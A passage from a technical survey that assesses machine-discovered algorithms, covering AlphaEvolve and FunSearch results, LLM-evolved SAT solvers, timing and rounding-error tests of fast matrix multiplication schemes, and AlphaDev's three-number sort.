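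Google researchers have since used AlphaEvolve on Ramsey numbers and the travelling-salesman problem. A Ramsey number is the smallest size at which every network must contain either a group of mutual acquaintances or a group of mutual strangers of given sizes. Finding a larger network that avoids both raises the lower bound on that number. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. AlphaEvolve found small graphs that strengthen the proven limit on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the shortest trip, assuming P ≠ NP. This result does not make any program faster.

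AlphaEvolve beat the record on a fifth of the open problems it attempted. Novikov and colleagues report that it matched the best known answer on roughly 75%, which leaves about 5% where it fell short. A match is hard to interpret because the known answer may already be the best possible, or the search may have got stuck at the same point as earlier searches.

The hit rate also depends on the choice of problems, which the mathematicians Terence Tao, Jordan Ellenberg and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes the system's main purpose as constructing objects that score well on some numerical measure, so problems without such a measure were poor candidates. Davis counts seven improvements in elementary geometry, five in real analysis and one in combinatorics. He also wonders whether the team tried the kissing problem in other dimensions. If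 it did, the list may include the success in 11 dimensions and omit a number of failures. The 20% is therefore a success rate on problems that experts picked to suit the tool, and it would be a mistake to apply it to open problems in general.

### FunSearch's packing rules

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and a program must place each before the next arrives. A common method scores every bin and puts the item in the one with the highest score. The standard best-fit rule chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved only the scoring function.

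It produced one rule for bins of capacity 150 and item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. The rule compares the space that an item would leave in a bin with ten thresholds and scores the bin accordingly. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what it does:

1. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the rule chooses among the tightest fits.
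2. Otherwise it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be an empty one.

FunSearch's rule never leaves between 8 and 21 units in a bin. If an item of size 60 arrives and two open bins have 75 and 100 units free, best fit uses the first and leaves 15 units, too few for any later item because the smallest has size 20. FunSearch's rule uses the second bin and leaves 40 units, enough for another item.

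On 1,000 test problems with 500 items each, the rule used an average of 2% fewer bins than best fit. It needs a long stream of items because it leaves space open for items that may come later, and best fit does better with fewer than 90 items. *X-evolve* (2025) reports the same pattern for FunSearch on a standard library of packing problems, where its rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum when each problem had 120 items and 2.47% more when each had 1,000.

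FunSearch's other rule is much harder to read. It is for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve whose shape and scale the experimenter can set. The rule's last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, for no apparent reason. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its decisions with those of a standard rule, item by item, to understand it. They found that it follows roughly the same principle as the first rule, which is to fill a bin exactly or leave at least about 20 units free.

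Once they knew the principle, they wrote it as a rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. An item goes into an existing bin if that would leave at most *a* or at least *b* units free, and into a new bin otherwise. With the best settings, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the evenly spread sizes and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull sizes. Finding those settings took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch had needed millions of language-model samples. They concede that it helped to know in advance that something better than best fit existed.

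FunSearch's rules did badly when the inputs changed. Herrmann and Pallez tested both on other uniform and Weibull distributions and found that neither was robust. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, the second rule did so badly that its result didn't fit on their chart. An earlier benchmarking study by Sim and colleagues had also found that evolved packing rules in general weren't robust. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) compared several evolved rules on nine combinations of bin capacity and number of items, all with Weibull sizes. FunSearch came first in only one, where the bin capacity was 100, the same as when it evolved its Weibull rule.

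The two-number rule isn't universal either. Herrmann and Pallez chose *a* and *b* separately for each distribution. With few items, the rule can use up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times the minimum number of bins, where *c* is the capacity, which is 27% more than the minimum for their Weibull settings. But a person can adjust *a* and *b* when the inputs change, while FunSearch's formula has nothing obvious to adjust.

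Herrmann and Pallez also suspect that nobody had studied these inputs before because few people thought them important. That seems too harsh for Weibull sizes, which *Online Bin Packing with Predictions* (2021) had already used to test online rules, as a model of real applications including a data-center problem from Google.

The rules reduce the number of bins needed. None of these tests measured time, and the rules would change it little because scoring takes a tiny part of any real packing job. If a bin is a server, using fewer bins can mean that more work fits on the same machines, which is how Google's evolved scheduling rule for its data centers produces a gain.

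Better decisions do save time in cache eviction. When a cache is full, a rule decides which item to throw out, and each wrong choice causes a slow fetch later. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) evolved eight eviction rules, each on one recorded stream of requests. Every rule matched or beat 14 established rules on the stream it was evolved on. Depending on the rule, it beat all 14 on 14% to 64% of the other streams from the same source. The evolved rule that did best on average still came second to GDSF, a rule that people wrote. These results are miss rates from simulations, and the evolved rules do more bookkeeping per request than the simplest rules, so the time saved on a real server would be smaller than the miss rates suggest.

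### Solvers for satisfiability

Engineers use satisfiability (SAT) solvers to check chip designs and software. Most solvers guess whether a variable is true or false, follow the consequences and learn a new constraint from each contradiction. If some set of values makes the formula true, the solver prints it. If none does, the solver can print a proof, which a separate verified program checks.

SAT solvers also have an annual contest in which outsiders do the timing, which is rare in this record. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. In the main track, each solver had 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas and had to give a proof when it answered that a formula was unsatisfiable. The ranking uses the PAR-2 score, which averages the running times and counts every unsolved formula as twice the time limit. Entrants must publish their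 source code.

Language models helped write the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, starting from a variant of Kissat, a leading human-written solver. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, had one model analyze strategies, another propose them and a third write the code. The models mainly changed the function that controls how the solver restarts its search.

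AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 formulas and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321. Their PAR-2 scores were 2,265 and 2,423 seconds. The penalty for six more unsolved formulas accounts for 150 seconds of the difference, so the new solver won by solving more formulas within the time limit, and the two differed little in speed on the rest. It solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up but four fewer unsatisfiable ones. Still, this result earns the grade "confirmed" because the organizers ran the test and the baseline was among the strongest available.

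SATLUTION, a system from Nvidia and the University of Maryland, made much larger changes. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave it the source code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one language model planned changes and another edited the code. The new solver had to compile, pass 115 easy tests and produce valid answers and proofs on a larger set. If it passed, the system timed it on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 computers, and returned the results to the planner.

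People contributed considerably by writing the evaluator and an initial rulebook, which banned shortcuts such as guessing that a formula is satisfiable. In a preliminary run of 20 cycles without the rulebook, seven cycles failed and eight produced much worse solvers. With the rulebook, SATLUTION overtook the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas after about 50 cycles and kept improving until the 70th. By then the code had grown by more than 10,000 lines, and the team could not say how much each change contributed.

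Yu and colleagues then ran the best evolved solvers on the 2025 formulas, which the search had not used. Their machines were faster than the competition's, so all the counts are higher than the official ones.

| Solver | Solved in the official run | Solved in the run by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION solver | did not compete | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public | 321 | 331 |

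Language models had already improved AE-Kissat-MAB, although the paper presents this result as a win over human-designed winners. The gain over Kissat-public is 16 formulas, or 5%. The grade is "timed" because SATLUTION's code is not public and no outsider appears to have repeated the comparison.

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, tried the opposite approach of writing a separate solver for each kind of formula. They had a coding agent write a solver for each of 189 families of formulas, each from a common source, using 80% of the family's examples. An agent run cost $37 and took an hour and a half on average. The researchers tested each solver on the remaining examples against whichever of four past competition winners had done best on that family's training examples.

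The specialized solvers had better scores on 64% of the families. On average, the PAR-2 score improved 12-fold, or 5-fold after adding the time to check the answers. These ratios include penalties for unsolved formulas, so they aren't pure speedups. On one family, adding checking time turned a 917-fold advantage into a score more than three times worse than the baseline's, because the new solver quickly produced proofs that took very long to check.

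Many of the specialized solvers work by recovering the problem behind the formula. One family of formulas, for example, encodes whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver processes only thousands of logical constraints, while the specialized one detects the board and counts its rows. But Green and colleagues found that the agents had picked known algorithms from the literature and implemented them well, rather than developing new ones. The programs are new, and some are far faster, but few would count as machine-discovered algorithms in the strict sense.

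The team also put specialized solvers into five real systems and timed the whole task on new inputs, with mixed results:

- For two chip-design projects, they beat the built-in tools even with checking included. In one of these, OpenTitan, they were 2.17 times as fast, but they could handle only eight of the 16 new circuits.
- For two software verifiers and a package manager, they didn't beat the built-in tools. On new inputs for one verifier, CBMC, the task took more than two and a half times as long even without checking.

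The built-in tools have advantages that don't show up when solvers run on their own. Some verifiers reuse work from one formula to the next, which the new solvers can't yet do, and many systems skip proofs. Writing a new solver also takes time. In simulations, it saved time overall for most families only when more than 2,000 formulas were waiting.

Green and colleagues report that a general solver assembled from over a hundred of their prototypes won the 2026 competition's SAT track, the ranking for satisfiable formulas. A different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall, and solved 276 formulas according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes.

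*LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an SMT solver that a coding agent wrote from scratch. SMT extends satisfiability with theories such as arithmetic. The agent's program solved nearly as many benchmark problems as the mature solvers z3 and cvc5, but only for a single theory.

In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, one of them running GPT-6 Astra, on scheduling, the travelling-salesman problem and three industrial challenges. They counted a solver as better if it found better answers within a time limit. When the agents started from scratch, they beat the human-made reference programs on a scheduling problem but remained far behind expert solvers on the travelling-salesman problem and two of the industrial challenges. When they started from existing solvers, they often made improvements that carried over to new inputs.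 But their improvement to EAX, one of the strongest travelling-salesman solvers, was no larger than a simple change to its parameters could achieve.

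## Timing tests of fast matrix multiplication

Strassen's method uses fewer operations than the textbook method once matrices reach 16 rows, but in timing tests on real chips it becomes faster only at thousands of rows. Timing tests can also show how much of a speedup comes from a newly discovered scheme and how much from careful programming, which usually contributes more.

### AlphaTensor's own timings

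AlphaTensor's basic reward depends only on the number of multiplications a scheme uses. To find schemes that run fast, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward at the end of each game, based on the scheme's running time on a particular chip. They did this for the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), and for a TPU, Google's AI chip. On matrices with 8,192 rows, the resulting schemes were a median of 8.5% faster than the standard routine on the V100 and 10.3% faster on the TPU.

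These schemes cut each matrix into a 4×4 grid and use 49 block products instead of the textbook method's 64. If the additions took no time, the schemes would be 64/49, or 1.31, times as fast. Additions and memory traffic therefore eliminated about two thirds of the possible gain.

Strassen's scheme, which needs as many products as AlphaTensor's when applied twice, also beat the standard routines in the same test. It gained less than AlphaTensor's schemes did, so the search accounts for only part of their gain. Faster versions of Strassen's method also existed by then. Jianyu Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn published one for GPUs in 2020 that gained 20–30% at large sizes (Sidebottom 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication*). The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the difference in gains suggests that AlphaTensor's advantage over Strassen depended heavily on how well each was programmed.

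Engineers at Tencent, Nvidia and several research institutes later ran AlphaTensor's code on newer hardware, and their results support the doubts. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code beat the chip's theoretical peak speed on a few very large shapes but was often slower than GEMM on small ones. On an Nvidia A100, its performance also dropped sharply for very long inputs, because the larger schemes needed too much on-chip memory and the program fell back to plain Strassen. AlphaTensor's hardware-tuned results get the grade "timed".

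### The break-even condition

Zhu and colleagues derive a condition that weighs the multiplications a fast scheme saves against the extra memory traffic from its block additions.

Suppose a chip multiplies an M×K matrix A by a K×N matrix B using a scheme ⟨m×k×n:r⟩. It performs F operations per second in matrix products and moves β numbers per second to or from main memory. GEMM takes 2MNK/F seconds on large matrices, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. The fast scheme has four stages:

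1. The chip reads A once and writes r combinations of its blocks. Each combination holds MK/(mk) numbers, so this stage moves MK(1 + r/(mk)) numbers.
2. It does the same with B, which moves NK(1 + r/(nk)) numbers.
3. It multiplies the r pairs of blocks, which takes 2MNK × r/(mkn) operations.
4. It adds up the products to form the result. If it does this before the products leave the chip, it writes only the MN numbers of the result.

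The scheme pays if the arithmetic it saves would take longer than the memory traffic it adds:

2MNK(1 − r/(mkn)) / [MK(1 + r/(mk)) + NK(1 + r/(nk)) + MN] > F/β.

The left side is the number of operations saved per number moved. The right side is the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to move one number.

Strassen's scheme for multiplying two square matrices with N = 4,096 rows saves an eighth of the 2N³ operations, or N³/4. The traffic is N²(2.75 + 2.75 + 1) = 6.5N² numbers, so the scheme saves N/26, or about 157, operations per number moved. Nvidia's H20 chip does 148 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, and moves 4 trillion bytes, or 2 trillion BF16 numbers, per second. It can therefore do 74 operations in the time it takes to move one number. Since 157 is more than 74, Strassen's scheme is faster here, and it would be for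 any square matrices with more than 26 × 74 = 1,924 rows.

By the same figures, GEMM needs 0.93 milliseconds at 4,096 rows. Strassen's scheme needs 0.81 for arithmetic and 0.05 for traffic, so it should be about 7% faster. Zhu and colleagues measured an average gain of 7.8% on this chip over a range of square matrices.

The threshold F/β differs widely between chips. The H20, a variant of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, has much less computing power but slightly more memory bandwidth, which suits fast schemes. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations and moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Its threshold is therefore about 590, and one step of Strassen's scheme should save time only for matrices with more than roughly 15,000 rows.

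### FalconGEMM

Zhu and colleagues' system, FalconGEMM, takes its coefficients from AlphaTensor's published code and generates programs for many kinds of chip. For each matrix shape, it uses the condition above to estimate the running time of every available scheme and picks the fastest. It uses ordinary GEMM if no scheme is predicted to be faster.

Much of the work on FalconGEMM went into reducing memory traffic. Earlier programs gave each of the r products to a different part of the chip, so several parts read the same blocks of A and B and had to take turns writing to the same block of the result. FalconGEMM instead has one processing unit handle all the numbers at the same position within the blocks. With Strassen's scheme, the unit reads four numbers of A and computes all seven combinations before it writes anything.

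That change created new problems. The H20 has 78 processing units, and at 4,096 rows Strassen's scheme has 1,792 tiles of work, in 256 groups of seven. If every group stays on one unit, some units get four groups and the rest of the chip waits for them, which wastes about 22% of the time. Splitting groups between two units fixed the imbalance, but the units then read data from places far apart in memory, so the cache missed more often. The extra traffic made the chip hit its power limit and lower its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz. Reordering the work solved this. On the H20, the straightforward version of Strassen's scheme gained 5.3% on average, and the final version gained the 7.8% mentioned above.

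Zhu and colleagues timed 960 matrix shapes from the layers of three large AI models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5 and the video generator HunyuanVideo. The gains are averages, measured against the fastest standard library they tested on each chip.

| Chip and number format | Gain over all shapes | Gain where FalconGEMM used a fast scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, 8-bit | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Nvidia H20, BF16 | 7.5% | 11.1% |
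| Nvidia A100, 32-bit | 11.8% | 17.0% |
| AMD processor, 32-bit | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Intel processor, 32-bit | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| ARM processor, 32-bit | 17.9% | 17.9% |

FalconGEMM was also 12% to 56% faster than AlphaTensor's own code, depending on the chip. The baselines were mostly the chip makers' libraries, but the AMD baseline was OpenBLAS, an open-source library, so the gain over OpenBLAS may be somewhat overstated.

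The team then added FalconGEMM to PyTorch, the software in which many AI models run, and timed the *prefill* stage, in which a model reads its prompt. On the H20, prefill was 11.5% faster with 8-bit numbers and 12.2% faster with BF16. On the A100, it was 18.1% faster with 32-bit numbers. These gains are larger partly because a model's weights don't change, so the program can combine the blocks of B once, in advance.

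The A100 result matters less in practice, because large models seldom use 32-bit numbers. In BF16, the A100 does about 16 times as many operations per second but moves only twice as many numbers, so its threshold rises from about 49 to 390. A single step of Strassen's scheme would then need matrices with more than 10,000 rows to save time.

Fast matrix multiplication is also a poor fit for the stage when a model writes its answer. The model then processes one new token (a word or part of one) per request at a time, so M is only the number of requests it handles together. Ordinary GEMM does fewer than 2M operations for each number it moves. On the H20, arithmetic can be the bottleneck only when M is above 37. Below that, a scheme that saves arithmetic but adds data movement can only be slower.

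Under the test, AlphaTensor's published schemes, taken as a set, get the grade "confirmed" because outsiders timed them against strong baselines. It is less clear how much the AI search contributed. The set includes Strassen's scheme, and AlphaTensor's 4×4 scheme uses no fewer products than two steps of Strassen's. The new schemes include ⟨3×4×5:47⟩ and ⟨4×4×5:63⟩, each of which saves one product, or about 2%, over the previous record. In simulated workloads, FalconGEMM's choice of scheme was 19% faster than GEMM and 11% faster than Strassen's scheme alone, but a set of older schemes would also have provided some of that 11%.

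### Mixed schemes on an Apple chip

Sidebottom's November 2026 study tested fast schemes on the M4 Pro, a chip for Apple's Mac computers. The baseline was GEMM, the standard matrix multiplication routine, from Apple's Accelerate library. A planner program timed the building blocks on the machine, which took 5 minutes for 32-bit numbers and 13 for 64-bit numbers, and then assembled a plan for each matrix size. A plan applies one or more schemes in sequence, each to the blocks of the one before, and uses GEMM to multiply the final, smallest blocks.

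| Rows | Number format | Apple's GEMM (seconds) | Plan (seconds) | Speedup | Plan's error as a share of GEMM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,456 | 32-bit | 0.0244 | 0.0204 | 1.20× | 0.42 |
| 6,912 | 32-bit | 0.194 | 0.137 | 1.41× | 0.57 |
| 13,824 | 32-bit | 1.551 | 0.907 | 1.71× | 0.38 |
| 3,456 | 64-bit | 0.0974 | 0.0715 | 1.36× | 0.58 |
| 6,912 | 64-bit | 0.765 | 0.445 | 1.72× | 0.61 |
| 13,824 | 64-bit | 6.138 | 3.265 | 1.88× | 0.50 |

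The speed of Apple's GEMM varied from run to run. Sidebottom compared every plan with GEMM's best time, so the speedups are slightly conservative. No scheme was faster than GEMM on matrices with fewer than about 3,000 rows for 32-bit numbers, or about 1,700 for 64-bit numbers.

All six plans rely on ⟨3×3×6:40⟩, which A. V. Smirnov found by numerical search and published in 2013, in a version that later mathematicians made more accurate. It uses 40 products instead of 54 and has an exponent of 2.774. The 48-product scheme that grew out of AlphaEvolve's discovery has a higher exponent, 2.7925, and none of the six plans uses it. It is useful mainly for sizes that aren't divisible by 3, such as 8,192 rows, where the best plan applies it twice and is 1.44 times as fast as Apple's GEMM with 32-bit numbers and 1.60 times as fast with 64-bit numbers.

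The schemes can't explain the whole speedup. Two rounds of ⟨3×3×6:40⟩ need only (40/54)², or 55%, as many block products as the textbook method. Even if the additions took no time, the plan would be at most 1.82 times as fast as a GEMM running at the same rate, yet the largest 64-bit plan was 1.88 times as fast. The rest comes from better use of the chip. Apple's GEMM keeps only two or three processor cores busy, while the plans run up to six GEMM calls at once and use other cores to prepare the next blocks. Choosing the number of simultaneous calls well cut the running time of the best plans by 6–14%, and preparing blocks in parallel cut the time of many of them by 8–22%.

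For 32-bit numbers, using the M4 Pro's built-in GPU is also a simpler way to go faster. With Apple's ordinary matrix routine, the GPU took 0.873 seconds at 13,824 rows, slightly less than the best plan on the main processor. Splitting the textbook product between the GPU and the processor took 0.801 seconds. Adding fast schemes cut this to 0.505 seconds, 3.1 times as fast as Accelerate. The fast schemes account for a factor of about 1.6, and the extra hardware for the rest.

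### What the 48th product adds

Reducing the number of products from 49 to 48 saves at most about 2% of the arithmetic, and the break-even condition for the H20 predicts a gain of the same size. For matrices with 4,096 rows, a 49-product scheme that runs as a single 4×4 step should be 18% faster than GEMM, and a 48-product scheme should be 20% faster.

Sidebottom timed one step of the 48-product scheme against two steps of Strassen's algorithm on the M4 Pro, using matrices with 13,824 rows and the same GEMM for both. With 32-bit numbers, the 48-product scheme was 5% faster, at 1.282 seconds against 1.353. With 64-bit numbers, it was 1% slower, at 5.026 seconds against 4.971. The times come from different runs, so differences this small may be noise.

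Saving one product can't explain the full 5%. The rest probably comes from memory traffic, since a single 4×4 step moves 12N² numbers through memory, while two separate steps of Strassen's scheme move about 22.7N². But a 49-product scheme done in a single step would move only 12.2N², so most of this reduction in traffic would be available without the discovery. In tests with exact arithmetic on two x86 processors, Dumas and colleagues likewise found the 48-product scheme and Strassen's within a few percent of each other at equal recursion depth.

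The grade therefore depends on the baseline. An independent test showed that the 48-product scheme, applied for a single step, is about 1.2 times as fast as Apple's GEMM, which is enough for a grade of "confirmed". The gain over a well-programmed Strassen implementation is too small to measure reliably.

Lowering the number of additions had a large effect on the calculated crossovers but almost none on measured speed. Sidebottom's program does all the additions of a step in one pass. It loads the matching number from every input block, computes all the combinations in the processor's registers and writes each result once, so the time depends on how many blocks it moves. Versions of the 48-product scheme with 201, 284 and 315 operations ran within 1% of one another.

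Sidebottom also tested one of Perminov's schemes, ⟨3×3×6:42⟩, whose coefficients are only −1, 0 and 1. It needs two more products than ⟨3×3×6:40⟩ but about a third as much arithmetic for its additions. Plans with one step of ⟨3×3×6:42⟩ were 3–10% slower than the same plans with ⟨3×3×6:40⟩, and most plans with two steps were 9–11% slower. Simple coefficients, which Perminov recommends for speed, didn't help because the arithmetic for the additions already took very little time.

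A pass also loses speed when it reads and writes more than about 64 blocks at once. AlphaEvolve's ⟨5×5×5:93⟩ saves slightly more per step than the 48-product scheme, but it handles 118 blocks, and its passes ran at half the usual bandwidth. Sidebottom screened 71 schemes in this way, including 13 from AlphaEvolve. Only ⟨3×3×6:40⟩ was worth adding to the planner's existing 2×2 and 4×4 schemes.

### Rounding error

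Computers store a 32-bit floating-point number to about seven significant digits and round every result. Strassen-type schemes can increase the rounding error because they add large terms and cancel them later.

Strassen's scheme computes c12 as p1 + p2, where p1 = a11(b12 − b22) and p2 = (a11 + a12)b22. If a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 0.1234567 and b22 = 1,000,000, the correct answer is 0.1234567, and the textbook method returns it to full precision. Strassen's scheme first computes 0.1234567 − 1,000,000, which rounds to −999,999.875 in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding p2 = 1,000,000 gives 0.125, which is off by more than 1%.

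When all the entries have similar sizes, this effect is small, and the plans on the M4 Pro had only 38–61% of GEMM's error. One reason is that GEMM computes each entry of the result as one long sum, which accumulates rounding errors. A fast scheme multiplies smaller blocks, so its sums are shorter, and each entry of the result averages over many products. The choice of coefficients also matters. Sidebottom used a version of each scheme that Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic had selected for accuracy from among equivalent ones. Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme, which is the usual one, roughly doubled the error at every step.

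Uneven inputs are a different matter. Sidebottom tested several kinds at 6,912 rows and measured the error in two ways. The overall error is the largest error in any entry, relative to the largest entry of the result. The entrywise error compares each entry's error with the size of the terms that make up that entry, so it also reveals damage to small entries. These are the 32-bit results:

| Inputs | Measure | Apple's GEMM | Plan | Plan with rescaling |
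|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, similar sizes | overall | 0.0000039 | 0.0000022 | 0.0000030 |
| Rows of A and columns of B shrink a million-fold | entrywise | 0.0000004 | 600 | 0.0000003 |
| Columns of A shrink a million-fold, rows of B grow to match | overall | 0.0000038 | 0.065 | 0.0000027 |
| Off-diagonal quarters a million times smaller | entrywise | 0.0000004 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

An entrywise error of 600 means that the smallest entries in the result have no correct digits. The overall error doesn't show this, because it depends only on the largest entries.

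Rescaling restores most of the lost accuracy. Before multiplying, the program scales rows and columns by powers of two to bring them to similar sizes, and it undoes the scaling afterwards. Scaling by powers of two causes no rounding in binary arithmetic, and the whole procedure adds at most about 4% to the plan's running time. Rescaling can't fix the last case, because large and small quarters share the same rows and columns, and scaling whole rows or columns can't even them out. GEMM remains accurate in that case.

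### Eight-bit numbers

Large AI models increasingly run on 8-bit numbers, which leave only three bits for the digits after the leading one. Fast schemes multiply sums such as a11 + a22, which usually don't fit into the 8-bit format, so the program computes them at higher precision and rounds them before multiplying.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) model the effect of this rounding in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*. Each product contributes to the squared error in proportion to three factors multiplied together: the sum of the squared weights on A's side, the same sum on B's side, and the sum of the squared weights with which the product enters the result. For p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22), which enters both c11 and c22, the contribution is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Strassen's other six products contribute 4 each, for a total of 32. The textbook method's eight products contribute 1 each, for a total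 of 8. Strassen's error should therefore be √(32/8) = 2 times the textbook error.

Other versions of the scheme do better, but Xie and colleagues proved that the total is at least 200/9 for every exact 2×2 scheme with seven products and real coefficients. In this model, the error is therefore at least 5/3 of the textbook method's, and each further step multiplies it by another 5/3. The bound on the coefficients is proven, but applying it to actual errors requires assumptions about how rounding errors behave.

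Tests on real models broadly support the ranking. Xie and colleagues compared versions of Strassen's scheme on 2,352 matrix products taken from five language models. The version with the lowest total had a smaller error than the classic one on 98.4% of them. They also ran two models of roughly 70 billion parameters on passages from Wikipedia:

- Qwen2.5-72B, with classic Strassen in 8-bit numbers, gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average than the original model did. The best version reduced this loss to about 5%.
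- For Llama-3.3-70B, the loss fell only from about 13% to 11%, and the evidence for an improvement was borderline.

These losses include the effect of 8-bit rounding, which would also occur with the textbook method. Tests on two sets of exam-style questions were too small to show whether the choice of version changes the models' answers.

The speed results depend on the chip in the way that the break-even condition predicts. Xie and colleagues timed the best version against the textbook 8-bit product on four matrix shapes per chip:

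| Chip | Change in speed from using Strassen's scheme |
|---|---|
| H20 | 3–8% faster |
| H200 | 10–15% slower |
| H100 | 11–21% slower |

The H20 result agrees with FalconGEMM's average of 7.6%. The H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory bandwidth, compute so quickly that preparing the blocks takes longer than the multiplication it replaces. FalconGEMM would presumably choose GEMM on these chips for most shapes, which would avoid a slowdown without giving a speedup.

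### Why vendor libraries still use the textbook method

Chip makers have known about Strassen's scheme for decades. IBM's numerical library ESSL has long included a routine called \_GEMMS, which applies Winograd's variant of the scheme up to four times. The routine is separate from the ordinary GEMM and carries a warning that it can be inaccurate when the inputs differ greatly in scale. According to Sidebottom, no vendor uses a fast scheme in its GEMM by default.

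ESSL's code is secret and runs only on IBM machines, so Sidebottom implemented the published algorithm for the M4 Pro. At its best depth, the algorithm ran 0.99 to 1.29 times as fast as Apple's GEMM, with 1.4 to 4.9 times the error. The mixed plans were 1.21 to 1.54 times as fast as this algorithm. Doing the additions in a single pass contributed a factor of only 1.04 to 1.10 to this speedup at the two sizes where he measured it separately. The rest came from the larger schemes and the parallel GEMM calls.

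The standard objection to fast matrix multiplication is that it is less accurate, and the new schemes only partly fix this. A vendor could offer them with rescaling switched on and a list of the inputs they handle badly. But GEMM guarantees a small error in every entry for any input, and a library that replaced it with one of these schemes without notice would no longer provide that guarantee.

Many important programs also call GEMM with matrix shapes that don't suit fast schemes. Standard software for solving systems of equations, including the benchmark that ranks supercomputers, multiplies a tall matrix by a wide one, with a shared dimension K of only a few hundred. By the break-even condition, one step of Strassen's scheme saves fewer than K/4 operations per number moved, however large the other dimensions are. For K = 256, it saves fewer than 64, which is below even the H20's threshold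 of 74.

The most promising users are in science and engineering, where programs in quantum chemistry, weather modeling and statistics multiply large matrices of 64-bit numbers. Sidebottom estimates that a computing center could save about 40% of the time it spends on these multiplications. He is skeptical about fast schemes for 8-bit and 16-bit AI work, because the extra rounding harms accuracy and chip makers can get more speed from narrower formats and more multipliers. He expects fast schemes will most likely reach users as an option for large matrices in a vendor's or open-source library, and names the open-source BLIS as the natural first candidate.

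## Timing tests of sorting and hashing routines

The best-known machine-discovered sorting routines come from DeepMind's AlphaDev and have been part of libc++, the standard C++ library of the open-source compiler project LLVM, since 2022. They are two to three times as fast as the code they replaced when sorting three to five numbers, but only about 1% faster when sorting 250,000. Fast matrix schemes, by contrast, save time only on very large inputs.

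### The assembly game

AlphaDev writes programs in assembly language, a readable form of the instructions that a processor executes. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes its search as a one-player game like AlphaTensor's. Each move appends one instruction to an initially empty program. Typical instructions copy a number from memory into a register (a storage slot on the processor), compare two registers, or copy one register into another only if the last comparison had a certain result. This last instruction, a conditional move, lets a program act on a comparison without an "if" whose outcome the processor has to predict.

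At each turn, the neural network takes as input the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. The reward has a part for correctness, based on how well the outputs match the sorted inputs, and a part for speed. The speed part is a penalty for length if the program has no branches. Length is a poor guide to the speed of programs with branches, so AlphaDev measures their running time on real machines. Because measuring is slow, a second part of the network learns to predict the time, and AlphaDev has to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generates.

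Testing can prove a short sorting routine correct. If a routine only compares and moves numbers, its behavior depends only on their relative order. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, so a routine that sorts all 13 correctly will sort any three numbers.

### The instruction that disappears from sort three

People usually write branchless small sorts as sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparators. A comparator swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. It takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three numbers takes three comparators, so the routine has 18 instructions, including three to load the numbers and three to store them.

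Call the three registers X, Y and Z. The first comparator orders Y and Z, so that Y ≤ Z. The other two comparators take eight instructions, which Danila Kutenin lists in *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022). They use a spare register T:

1. Copy Z into T.
2. Compare X with Z.
3. If X was larger, copy X into Z.
4. If X wasn't larger, copy X into T.
5. Copy T into X.
6. Compare T with Y.
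7. If Y isn't larger than T, copy Y into X.
8. If Y isn't larger than T, copy T into Y.

After step 4, Z holds the larger of the original X and Z, and T holds the smaller. AlphaDev's version leaves out step 5. If X, Y and Z start as 7, 2 and 5, step 3 puts 7 into Z, and T holds 5. Step 5 would put 5 into X, but step 7 overwrites X with 2. Step 8 then puts 5 into Y, so X, Y and Z hold 2, 5 and 7.

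The shortcut is safe for every input. If Y isn't larger than T, step 7 overwrites X, so the result of step 5 would be lost. If Y is larger than T, then T can't hold the original Z, because the first comparator has ensured that Y isn't larger than Z. T must therefore hold the original X, and copying it back into X would change nothing.

If the inputs are 5, 3 and 3, T and Y are equal after step 4, and step 7 has to copy Y into X. A version that copied only when Y was strictly smaller would leave 5 in X and lose one of the 3s. The code in libc++ copies on ties.

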